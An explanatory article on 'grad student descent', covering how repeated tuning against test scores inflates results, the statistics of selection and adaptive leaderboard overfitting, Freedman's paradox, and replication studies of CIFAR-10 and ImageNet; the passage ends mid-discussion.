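# Grad student descent: how researchers' choices leak test results into human and AI-assisted research

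## What is grad student descent?

Grad student descent is a joking name in machine learning for the search for a better model by manual trial and error, guided by the scores of earlier attempts. It is a pun on gradient descent, the algorithm that fits most neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the training data. In grad student descent, a person changes something about the model, looks at the new score and uses it to choose the next change. The scores carry information about the test data into the model, even when no program trains on those data.

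Suppose a student is building a model to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. She has 1,000 labelled photographs for testing and never trains the model on them. Over a month, she makes fifty changes to the model. After each one, she retrains it and checks the test score, keeping the change only if the score rose. At the end, she reports the final model's test score.

The student's training program has never read a test label, yet the test labels helped determine the final model. Suppose the seventeenth change corrected five wrong answers but introduced four new errors, raising the number of correctly classified photographs from 812 to 813, so she kept it. If one of the five corrected photographs had carried the opposite label, the old model would have scored 813 and the new one 812, and she would have undone the change. Changes eighteen to fifty would then have started from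 a different model, and she might well have tried different ones.

Looking at test results before settling on a model is the same kind of fault as training on the test set, though a smaller one. Fifty decisions to keep or undo a change convey much less information about the test set than a thousand labels do. The blogger mathbabe (2011) therefore goes too far in saying that, for anyone who has looked at the results early, the test set is just another part of the training set. Researchers divide their data the way they do to avoid this fault.

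### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers usually protect against this by dividing their data into three parts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, distinguishes the parts by what people optimise on each. A program fits the model's parameters on the training set, updating them every few milliseconds or seconds. Researchers use the validation set, also called the development set, to choose the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers) and the rest of the design, and each update takes minutes to days. They use the test set to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new data. "Holdout" means any data that researchers keep back from training and use for scoring.

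The textbook's entry for the validation set lists "Grad student descent" among the optimisation algorithms, next to Bayesian optimisation and random search, in which software picks the next setting. So manual search is legitimate on the validation set, and the student's mistake was to do hers on the test set.

Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge call for a separate validation set whenever someone might change the experimental conditions after the first test, even if no program tunes parameters automatically. Ideally, researchers would use the test data only once.

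The strictness follows from what a test score estimates, which is the model's accuracy on new data. Suppose that accuracy is *a*, and the test examples are drawn at random from the same source as the new data. The model gets each example right with probability *a*, so its expected score is also *a*. A particular test set may be easy or hard, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low. This calculation assumes that nobody consulted the test examples when choosing the model. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout score is accurate only when the model is independent of the holdout data, and that when a team modifies its model in response to a holdout score, the model comes to depend on that data.

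Picking the best of several models is enough to break the assumption. Let *k* models have true accuracies a₁, …, aₖ and measured accuracies â₁, …, âₖ on the same test set, and let the student report the highest measured value. Then

E[max âⱼ] ≥ max aⱼ ≥ E[true accuracy of the model she picks].

The first inequality holds because the highest measured accuracy is never below the measured accuracy of the truly best model, which on average equals that model's true accuracy. The second holds because no model she picks can be truly better than the best one. So the reported score is, on average, higher than the chosen model's true accuracy, unless the same model would have won on every possible test set. The gap tends to grow with the number of attempts and shrink with the size of the test set.

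The same thing happens on a validation set, but it does less harm there because the validation score is only needed to rank the candidates. Researchers can then get an unbiased score for the winner from a test set that played no part in the choice. The validation-test gap is the difference between the winner's validation score and its score on that test set, and it estimates how much of the validation score came from selection.

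The inequality applies to a list of models that the student chose beforehand, but each of her fifty models depended on the scores of the ones before it. This is adaptive reuse, which means repeatedly scoring on the same data when earlier scores influence what the researcher tries next. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from fitting accidents of the reused data and disappears on fresh data. A researcher can do a lot of adaptive reuse with little adaptive overfitting.

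### Two faults that look similar

A test score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to repeated scoring, and these have different remedies.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a company trains a language model on web text that includes a mathematics exam and its answer key, then tests the model on that exam. The model's first score is already inflated, although nobody has tuned anything in response to it. Mucsányi and colleagues caution that the training sets of large language models are so big that nobody can be certain a given task was absent from them, but they do not measure a case of contamination.

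In a faulty split, the researcher divides the data so that the test part is not really new. Meiklejohn, in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, gives an example that uses pairs of performances from live concert recordings. Each pair goes to either training or the holdout, but one performance can belong to several pairs. Performance A can therefore train the model as part of the pair (A, B) and then appear again in the held-out pair (A, C). Dividing the performances before forming the pairs prevents this.

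The student with the fifty changes had no test photographs in her training data and had split her data correctly, so a cleaner training set or a better split would not have helped her. Meiklejohn's own description of a holdout does cover her case. He treats a holdout as a promise that the evidence for the final evaluation was unavailable to the researcher, and so did not help to choose the model, its features, its thresholds or the story the researcher tells about it. Once the evidence has influenced any of those choices, moving the files to another folder does not restore the promise.

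### The origin of the term

Wiktionary's *graduate student descent* attributes the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester, based on two second-hand reports. A slide presentation by Nicolas Pinto from December 2011 quotes McAllester as saying "This is graduate student descent". In a 2015 tweet, Tim Vieira recalls that he got "Graduate Descent", the name of his blog, from McAllester in 2011. The earliest dated use in the entry is a tweet by Kat Scott from 6 April 2011, eight months before Pinto's slides. She called it her phrase of the day and explained it as optimisation through tweaking by graduate students. The attribution to McAllester is therefore plausible but not firmly documented.

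Most writers use the term only for manual tuning. Wiktionary defines it as choosing hyperparameters by hand in an ad hoc manner. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), a survey, treats it as a synonym of "babysitting", in which a student tries many settings based on experience, guesswork or earlier results, and stops when satisfied or when the deadline arrives. Jamieson's *Hyperband* slides for the 2026 AISTATS conference still apply the term to the step where a person looks at the finished runs and picks the next configuration.

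The leak of test information is a consequence of this practice, not part of its definition. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), another survey, warns that a person who lets results guide a manual search may inadvertently exploit patterns in the validation data. It adds that manual searches are hard to reproduce because the steps that led to the final configuration are difficult to track. This makes the first problem worse, because without a record of the attempts, a reader cannot work out how far to discount the winning score.

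### Hypotheses after the fact and forking paths

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) gives the most critical account of the practice. It describes a search that begins with a baseline design or an earlier record-holder, which several graduate students modify by trial and error, without a sound hypothesis. When a change brings a marginal gain, they continue in that direction until they reach a local optimum, often a publishable result, and then they invent an explanation.

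Gencoglu and colleagues concede that the method has often worked, and they explain why people resort to it. Nobody can easily deduce from theory how a setting will affect a neural network's performance, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so researchers can't try them all. They object that researchers reuse one limited dataset to find the "optimal" solution and often omit a final test on untouched data. They also cite Reimers and Gurevych, who found that changing only the seed of the random number generator could produce statistically significant differences in the performance of leading methods. A student who keeps whatever raises the score will therefore keep some changes that seemed to help only because of a lucky seed.

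Gencoglu and colleagues do not measure how common this is. They are reflecting on their own field, and their statement that most research effectively uses the test set as a validation set is an expectation based largely on the pressure to beat earlier results.

The "HARK" in their title stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them. If the student finds that change thirty-one helped, and then writes in her paper that theory had led her to expect it, she is HARKing. This doesn't change the test score, but it hides the search that produced it, because the reader sees one idea and one confirmation instead of fifty attempts.

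Statisticians face the same problem outside machine learning. Hardt illustrates it with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst wants to explain blood pressure using hundreds of diet variables. She picks the foods that correlate positively with blood pressure in her sample, fits a regression on only those foods, and reports the p-value of a standard test. That p-value is valid only if she chose the foods without looking at the data. Because she chose them for their correlation in the same sample, the result can look significant even when diet has no effect.

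She ran only one regression, but a single analysis can be biased if other data would have led the analyst to a different one. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the "garden of forking paths". Another sample would have put other foods on her list, and she would have tested those with equal confidence. The same problem affects test scores. Suppose a student plans to keep tuning if her first test score is below 90 percent, but it comes out at 91 and she stops. She has looked only once, but under her plan she reports a first score only when it is 90 or above, so on average her procedure overstates the accuracy of her models.

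One response is to decide everything in advance, which is called pre-registration in the empirical sciences. Gencoglu and colleagues propose a version for machine learning called results-blind review. Researchers submit a clear hypothesis and an experimental design. Reviewers suggest improvements to the methods and decide whether to accept the paper before the researchers run any experiments. The paper is published whatever the outcome, with a thorough discussion.

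The proposal would remove much of the reward for a high score and would make HARKing difficult, because the hypothesis is on record. Researchers could still tune on the test set after acceptance unless the approved design also limits how often they may use it. Gencoglu and colleagues do not think the proposal would suit every publication, mainly because good reviewers are scarce. Hardt considers pre-registration generally too restrictive for the way people now analyse data. He would rather let analysts adapt their analyses and instead change how holdout scores are released to them.

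### Where the leak occurs

Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a published example of this leak. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* belongs to a line of research that aims to build models that can handle kinds of pictures they weren't trained on. The benchmark has four kinds: art paintings, cartoons, sketches and photographs. Researchers train a model on three kinds and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each kind has been left out once. The paper compared a baseline with three variants of a training technique. Average accuracy on the left-out kinds was 79.94 percent for the baseline and 81.05, 82.03 and 82.91 percent for the variants. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the researchers then used these averages to choose their design, so the supposedly unseen pictures helped select it. The results therefore don't show how much of the three-point gain would remain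 on a fifth kind of picture.

Information about the test set can leak within a project even if no one computes a test score. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a 2005 post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, has an entry for "human-loop overfitting". In its example, a person runs a clustering algorithm on the training and test examples together and uses the resulting picture to help choose a learning method. Its suggested remedy is to keep the test examples away from the human.

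When a community shares a benchmark, the leak can occur even if each researcher behaves well. The same post describes "overfitting by review", in which ten people submit papers to a conference and the one with the best result gets in. Even if each of them used the test set only once, the published score is biased upward because it was selected as the highest of ten. Later researchers then start from the published paper.

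Shared benchmarks have encouraged this kind of climbing from early on. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, recounts how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, made common test data the standard way to measure speech recognition in the 1980s. The chapter quotes Kenneth Ward Church, who recalled that researchers at first objected to two tests a year but then began to test themselves every hour. The test results made progress visible to funders and showed which direction to take next.

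Labelling one data split "validation" and another "test" does little to prevent this leakage. The standard ImageNet competition dataset, a collection of labelled photographs, includes 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, but the organisers did not release the test labels. Mucsányi and colleagues note that researchers therefore report results on the validation images, which they can also use for tuning. They think researchers can only "spoil the test set less", because comparing methods on a benchmark already means making decisions based on test results. Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that critics similarly worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time and that the scores then misrepresent what models can do.

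Test results can also leak between people and the AI agents they steer. An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs experiments in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step, so it can make the student's fifty changes for her. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that an example in the appendix of MLAgentBench, an agent benchmark, exposes test feedback during tuning. Jessica Hullman, in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, suggests that giving several agents access to different parts of the data might avoid some of these problems. But the separation fails if the person in charge reads every agent's results and rewrites their instructions accordingly, because the instructions then pass information from one part of the data to agents working on another.

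## How much can a score rise through selection alone?

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, and the excess is easiest to calculate when all the scores come from guessing. Suppose a test set has n = 4,000 items, each labeled 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. A contestant submits k = 400 classifiers, meaning rules that give every item a label, and each classifier also tosses a fair coin for every item. All 400 have a true accuracy of 50 percent, so any amount by which a score exceeds 50 percent is luck.

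How much luck the contestant can collect depends on whether she fixed all her classifiers beforehand or built some of them after seeing scores.

### The best of 400 fixed models

Take a single classifier with true accuracy *a*, and write down 1 for each item it gets right and 0 for each item it gets wrong. Each of these numbers has mean *a* and variance *a*(1 − *a*). The measured accuracy is the average of n such numbers, so if the items are independent its variance is *a*(1 − *a*)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy:

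σ = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/n).

A coin-flip classifier's score on 4,000 items has a standard deviation of σ = √(0.25/4,000) = 0.0079, or 0.79 percentage points, which is about 32 items. Roughly two thirds of such classifiers will score between 49.2 and 50.8 percent.

The student with the cat and dog photographs had only 1,000 test items, so at 81 percent accuracy her standard error was about 1.2 percentage points. When she compared two versions of her model, only the photographs they classified differently mattered. Her seventeenth change made the model get five more photographs right and four others wrong. If the change made no real difference, each of those nine was equally likely to go either way, and the net gain would typically vary by √9 = 3 photographs. Her gain of one photograph was no evidence of an improvement.

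Now let the contestant report only the best of her 400 scores. Write Zⱼ for the amount by which classifier j's score exceeds its true accuracy. With this many items, Zⱼ closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[max Zⱼ]) ≤ E[exp(t·max Zⱼ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·Zⱼ)] = k·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and the last is the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Zⱼ] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, which leaves

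E[max Zⱼ] ≤ σ·√(2 ln k).

For k = 400, ln k is 5.99 and √(2 × 5.99) is 3.46, so the formula gives an upper bound of 3.46 × 0.79 = 2.7 points. The true value approaches this bound only slowly as k grows. The largest of 400 independent normal draws is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best coin-flip classifier should appear about 2.97 × 0.79 = 2.3 points above chance.

A score of 52.3 percent would look respectable if the contestant showed it alone, since it is almost three standard errors above chance. But the inflation is modest for 400 attempts and grows very slowly with more. The best of 4,000 classifiers would appear only about 2.9 points above chance.

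The calculation also assumes the candidates are equally good. If one classifier is truly better than the rest by many standard errors, it will score highest on almost any test set, so choosing it inflates the score only a little.

### A bound for all the scores at once

The average says little about an unlucky test set. For that, statisticians use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays far from its mean. For one classifier that nobody chose by looking at the test items, with measured accuracy â,

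Pr(|â − *a*| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

With k classifiers, the chance that at least one score strays by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate chances. This step is the union bound, and it gives

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n).

To find the margin that holds with probability 1 − d, set the right-hand side equal to d. Then 2ε²n = ln(2k/d), and

ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n)).

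In the example, with d = 0.05, 2k/d is 16,000 and its natural logarithm is 9.68. Dividing that by 2n = 8,000 gives 0.00121, whose square root is 0.035. So there is at least a 95 percent chance that all 400 scores are within 3.5 points of their true values.

The same formula gives a margin of 2.1 points for a single classifier and 4.7 points for a million. If researchers wrote down all their models before scoring any, they could compare a great many on one test set and widen the margin by only a few points.

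Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study leaderboards in machine learning competitions. They prove that even for k classifiers fixed in advance, no method of computing scores from n test items can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k/n) in reporting how good the best one is.

### The step that fails

Now let each classifier depend on the scores before it. Blum and Hardt write this as

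fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁),

where fₜ is the classifier in round t, Rₜ is its reported score and A is the analyst's rule for choosing the next one, such as the student's rule of keeping only the changes that raised her score.

The proof fails before the union bound, when it applies Hoeffding's inequality to fₜ. The inequality requires the n right-or-wrong results to be independent draws with mean *a*, which holds only if the analyst chose the classifier without information about those n items. Earlier scores contain such information, and the analyst used them to choose fₜ. The union bound itself still holds, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances, even if the events depend on each other.

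In an extreme case, the inequality fails badly. Any particular list of 4,000 guesses has a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching all the coin-toss labels. But one of the possible lists always matches them, and an analyst who knew the labels could submit that list and score 100 percent, even though every classifier's true accuracy on this task is 50 percent.

We can repair the proof, but it then has to cover many classifiers that the analyst will never submit. Before anyone tosses the coins for the labels, we can draw her whole plan as a tree. The tree starts with her first classifier and has a branch for each possible score, leading to the classifier she would submit next. (If she also tosses coins of her own, she does so before we draw the tree.) Because the tree does not depend on the labels, Hoeffding's inequality applies to every classifier in it. Blum and Hardt use such a tree to prove a guarantee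 for the Ladder, their protected leaderboard.

The union bound must now cover the whole tree. Suppose the analyst submits 400 fixed classifiers, notes only whether each one scored above or below half, and then builds a final classifier from those 400 answers. She could end up with any of 2⁴⁰⁰ final classifiers. Replacing k with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula for the margin changes ln k to 400·ln 2 = 277. The margin is then √((277 + ln 40)/8,000) = 0.187, or 18.7 points instead of 3.5. In general, the margin grows from the order of √(ln k/n) to the order of √(k/n), and it grows further if she reacts to the exact scores.

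To prove that an analyst can inflate a score as far as a weaker guarantee allows, someone has to show how to do it.

### A majority vote of coin flips

The contestant submits her 400 coin-flip classifiers as before and sees that about half score below 50 percent. She swaps the 0s and 1s in each of those, which turns a score of 49.2 percent into 50.8. For her final submission, she gives each item the label that most of the 400 classifiers chose, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

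After the flipping, every classifier scores at least 50% on the public labels. A normal variable's average distance from its mean is √(2/π) = 0.80 standard deviations, and one standard deviation here is 0.79 percentage points, so the classifiers now score on average 0.80 × 0.79 = 0.63 points above 50%. On average, then, each one is right about a given public label with probability 0.5063.

That advantage is tiny, but the vote combines 400 of them. On one item, the expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.5063 = 202.5, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25) = 10. The majority is right when the number of correct votes exceeds 200, which is 2.5 votes, or a quarter of a standard deviation, below the expected number. The probability of this is Φ(0.25) = 0.60, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

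The same steps work for any k and n. The expected surplus of correct votes is k × 0.80/(2√n), the standard deviation is √k/2, and dividing one by the other gives

public score of the vote ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n)).

With k = 400 and n = 4,000, √(k/n) is 0.316, and 0.8 × 0.316 is 0.253. Since Φ(0.253) is 0.60, the vote gets about 2,400 of the 4,000 public labels right, 400 more than chance. The score is ten points too high, almost three times the 3.5-point bound for fixed models. The vote is right half the time on fresh items, because the contestant used the public scores to decide which classifiers to flip, and those scores contain no information about any other coin toss.

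The table gives the inflation, in points above the true 50 percent, for different numbers of classifiers on the same 4,000 items.

| Classifiers (k) | Best single one, on average | Bound for fixed models (95%) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 1,600 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 19.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 28.8 |

Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the inflation of the vote and barely changes the other two columns. The vote's inflation depends only on the ratio of k to n, so 100 submissions would inflate it as much on a test set of 1,000 items as 400 do here.

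The first 400 submissions in this procedure are not adaptive, and their scores stay within the bound for fixed models. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, and it accounts for all of the excess. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses the same design on a leaderboard that weighs several criteria. The analyst makes k − 1 random submissions and then one adaptive submission, the vote. With 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, the error grew as the leaderboard used more criteria, until the number of submissions limited further growth.

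Voting is also more efficient than the obvious way of cheating, which is to start from one random list of labels, change one label per submission and keep the change if the score rises. The contestant learns one label for certain from each attempt. After 400 attempts she knows 400 labels and guesses the other 3,600, so she gets about 400 + 1,800 = 2,200 right, or 55 percent. The vote reaches 60 percent because she learns a little about all 4,000 labels from every random classifier. Changing one label at a time overtakes voting only after about 1,500 submissions, and it requires scores exact enough to show a difference of one item in 4,000.

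*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) runs such an attack on a leaderboard of 1,000 items and compares it to boosting, a family of learning methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out that, unlike a boosting program, an attacker cannot give more weight to particular items in the test set. The attacker can, however, choose which predictors to submit.

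### The simulation on a standard leaderboard

Blum and Hardt introduced this attack and tested it on a simulated leaderboard of the kind used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Such a leaderboard returns the score of every submission, rounded to five decimal places. Their version of the attack drops classifiers that score below 50 percent instead of flipping them. With 400 submissions, only about 200 therefore vote, and the approximation gives Φ(0.8·√(200/4,000)), or 57 percent, instead of 60.

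The experiment used 12,000 random labels, with 4,000 for the public leaderboard and 8,000 as an independent test, and averaged the results over five runs. The public score of the final vote was strongly biased, and the bias grew quickly with the number of submissions. On the 8,000 labels not used for the leaderboard, the vote stayed close to chance. The attacker did not need to know which of the 12,000 labels counted towards the public score.

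More generally, they prove that with probability 2/3, the public error of the vote is at most 1/2 − c·√(k/n) for some positive constant c. So on a standard leaderboard, the gap between the reported and the true error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Apart from constants, the repaired bound grows at the same rate for an analyst who notes only whether each score is above or below half, so its growth rate is correct for that kind of feedback.

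Rounding the scores offers little protection. The proof requires the reported scores to be accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, because the attacker needs to tell only on average which classifiers were lucky. Rounding to five decimal places would start to interfere with the attack only if there were more than ten billion labels.

### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before machine learning competitions existed. David Freedman used a simulation in 1983 to demonstrate the mistake that the analyst makes in Hardt's blood-pressure example.

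Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors, so no predictor had any real connection with the outcome. He used all 50 to fit a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors. He then calculated each predictor's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real connection. Finally, he fitted a second regression using only the predictors with a p-value below 0.25.

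Freedman repeated this ten times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it 1,000 times. The F-test, which tests whether the predictors together explain more than chance would, gave an average p-value of 0.50 for the first regression, as it should for pure noise, and 0.011 for the second, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. A reader who saw only the second regression would conclude that the predictors worked.

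The share of the variation that the regression explained fell from 50 to 31 percent because the second regression had far fewer predictors. About a quarter of 50 unrelated predictors (12 or 13) should pass the first screening. That many predictors, chosen without looking at the data, would explain about 12 or 13 percent of the variation in 100 rows by chance. The analyst's predictors explained 31 percent because she had kept the ones that happened to fit best. The F-test compares them with predictors chosen without looking at the data, so the effect of her selection looks like a real relationship.

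Screening predictors can increase the number of false findings. In one run with 150 rows and 100 unrelated predictors, Economics and R's *p values sample size and data mining* (2018) found 5 predictors significant at the 5 percent level, as expected by chance. Dropping every predictor with a p-value above 0.25 and refitting the model left 37 predictors, 19 of them significant. With 63 fewer predictors in the model, the remaining estimates looked more precise, so chance associations that had missed the threshold now passed it. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson note in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2009) that the problem is worst when the number of data points is similar to the number of variables.

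The same post contains a simulation that comes closer to grad student descent. An analyst wants to show that one particular predictor matters, though it is noise like the rest. He tries removing the other predictors one at a time, keeps each removal only if it lowers the p-value of his chosen predictor, and stops when no removal helps. In a single run with 150 rows and 100 predictors, he removed 49 of them and the p-value fell from 0.70 to 0.003. Over 1,000 simulations, he got it below 0.01 in 94 percent of cases. More data made the same search much less harmful, as it does with test sets. In one run with 10,000 rows, he removed 52 predictors and the p-value fell only from 0.61 to 0.37.

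An analyst can distort a result without choosing predictors. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) considers someone who reports a regression only if the overall F-test is significant. This resembles the student who planned to stop tuning once her score reached 90 percent, because in both cases whether a result is reported depends on the result itself.

In both Freedman's procedure and the majority vote, the analyst picks the pieces that happened to fit the data, combines them, and scores the combination on the same data. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) made this connection explicit in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* by turning Freedman's paradox into an attack on a leaderboard.

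They used brain-scan measurements from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study to predict each person's score on a test of mental ability. They split the people into training, public leaderboard and final scoring sets of roughly equal size, and shuffled the mental-ability scores within each set so that no measurement could really predict them. Then they fitted a separate regression for each of 300 measurements on the training data, submitted all 300 to the leaderboard and combined the best-ranked measurements in one larger regression.

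They repeated this for 1,000 shuffles. As they raised the number of combined measurements from 1 to 30, the public error fell while the error on the final scoring set rose. The selected model got worse on new data because every useless measurement added noise to its predictions, whereas the majority vote of coin flips was merely useless on new data.

### Worst cases and ordinary research

The 60 percent score is close to a worst case. To reach it, someone has to submit hundreds of classifiers she knows are useless, then combine them in a way that serves only to raise the public score. A researcher who wants a good model tries changes she expects to help on any data, and she can usually learn something real about the task from a training set. The formula √(k/n) doesn't estimate how much she will overfit.

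Some of the regression examples are closer to ordinary practice. An analyst may, in good faith, drop weak predictors and refit on the same data, and Freedman showed that this alone can make noise look like a finding. But his simulation has no real effects and only two rows of data per predictor. The same practice does less damage when there are real effects and plenty of data.

These calculations show that a long search on a fixed test set can produce a large false gain without breaking any leaderboard rule, and that a bound for fixed models cannot rule this out. How often researchers produce such gains has to be measured. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined the submissions to a real Kaggle competition.

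## Did years of reuse spoil the famous benchmarks?

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST for more than twenty. To find out whether this spoiled a benchmark, researchers have to build a second test set from the same source by the same procedure, then score old and new models on both. Nobody has tuned a model on the new set, so adaptive overfitting cannot raise any score on it.

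A lower score on the new set does not prove overfitting, because the new examples may simply be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate the possible causes. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy on the kind of data the old set came from, and *a*′ its true accuracy on the kind of data the new set came from. Then

old score − new score = (old score − *a*) + (*a* − *a*′) + (*a*′ − new score).

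The gap between the old score and *a* contains the adaptive overfitting. The gap between *a* and *a*′ is the difference in difficulty. The gap between *a*′ and the new score is due to chance, and with 10,000 new images it should rarely exceed one percentage point.

If a single model scores lower on the new test set than on the old one, the cause could be overfitting or a harder test. Comparing many models of different ages can separate the two. Later models come out of more rounds of tuning on the old set, so if that tuning mostly fitted quirks of that set, their scores should drop more on the new one. Each extra point on the old set would then bring less than a point on the new set, and some models would change rank. A harder test would lower every model's score but should leave the better models ahead.

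### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Its creators picked the pictures from a larger collection, Tiny Images, and paid students to check the labels. Recht and colleagues built a new set of 2,000 pictures from the same collection, with two graduate students on the team taking on the labelling. They also matched the mix of search keywords behind each class. Their earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), lists each keyword's share. Horses found under "arabian", for example, make up 1.14 percent of the new set and 1.12 percent of the original.

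For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Photographs with a high selection frequency tend to be easier to recognise. The team mixed original ImageNet photographs into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then sampled ten new photographs per class with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals. They followed the procedure used to build the validation set because most researchers tuned on that set, so overfitting should show up there.

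Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results, in percent, from weaker to stronger models.

| Benchmark | Model | Old set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
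| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

These are large losses. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the accuracy of the best ImageNet model of 2018 fell from 96 to 90 percent, a level between those of the 2013 and 2014 competition winners.

But the later models did not lose more. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to each benchmark:

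CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one (95 percent interval 1.63 to 1.76). For ImageNet, the corresponding gain was 1.11 points (1.07 to 1.19). The feared adaptive overfitting would have made gains on the new test sets smaller than those on the old ones. The models' ranking also changed little, with none of the fifteen models in the paper's main table moving more than three places.

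The slopes are a little less reassuring than they look, because a harder test can raise a slope above 1 even if nothing else has changed. Recht and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, as in the majority-vote calculation. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the new set is harder on average but equally varied, then Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. If it falls by 0.5, a classifier that scored 90 percent on the old set gets 78 percent on the new one, and a classifier that scored 98 percent gets 94. The gap between them grows from 8 points to 16 because the better classifier was already close to 100 percent on the old set.

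So the slope should be above 1 if there is no overfitting, and a measured slope above 1 doesn't rule out a small amount of it. As a rough estimate, if the new ImageNet set is harder by just the amount that lowers AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, the same formula predicts 73.7 percent for the best model, which actually scored 72.2. The 1.5-point gap could come from overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty in the new set. Recht and colleagues also don't claim that their formula is the true explanation of the pattern.

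They also point out that a fresh set of this kind cannot reveal overfitting that affects all models equally. If tuning had added three points to every score, old and new, the order and the slope would be the same. To measure such inflation, researchers need new data that are no harder than the old.

### Why the new ImageNet was harder

The size of the drop on ImageNet depended heavily on how the team chose among correctly labelled photographs. Besides the matched set, they built one from photographs that at least 70 percent of workers had selected and another from the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set and 3.2 points lower on the 70 percent set, but 2.1 points higher on the most-selected set. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the weakest and strongest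 networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and some networks built to match it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched set was not a fair comparison, even though its average selection frequency was 73 percent, close to the 71 percent for the original photographs. Selection frequencies from about ten workers are noisy, and the team that built the matched set had used them to pick its photographs.

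Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and looks for coins in pile B that match those in pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and appear to match perfectly, but it will land heads only about five times in its next ten flips.

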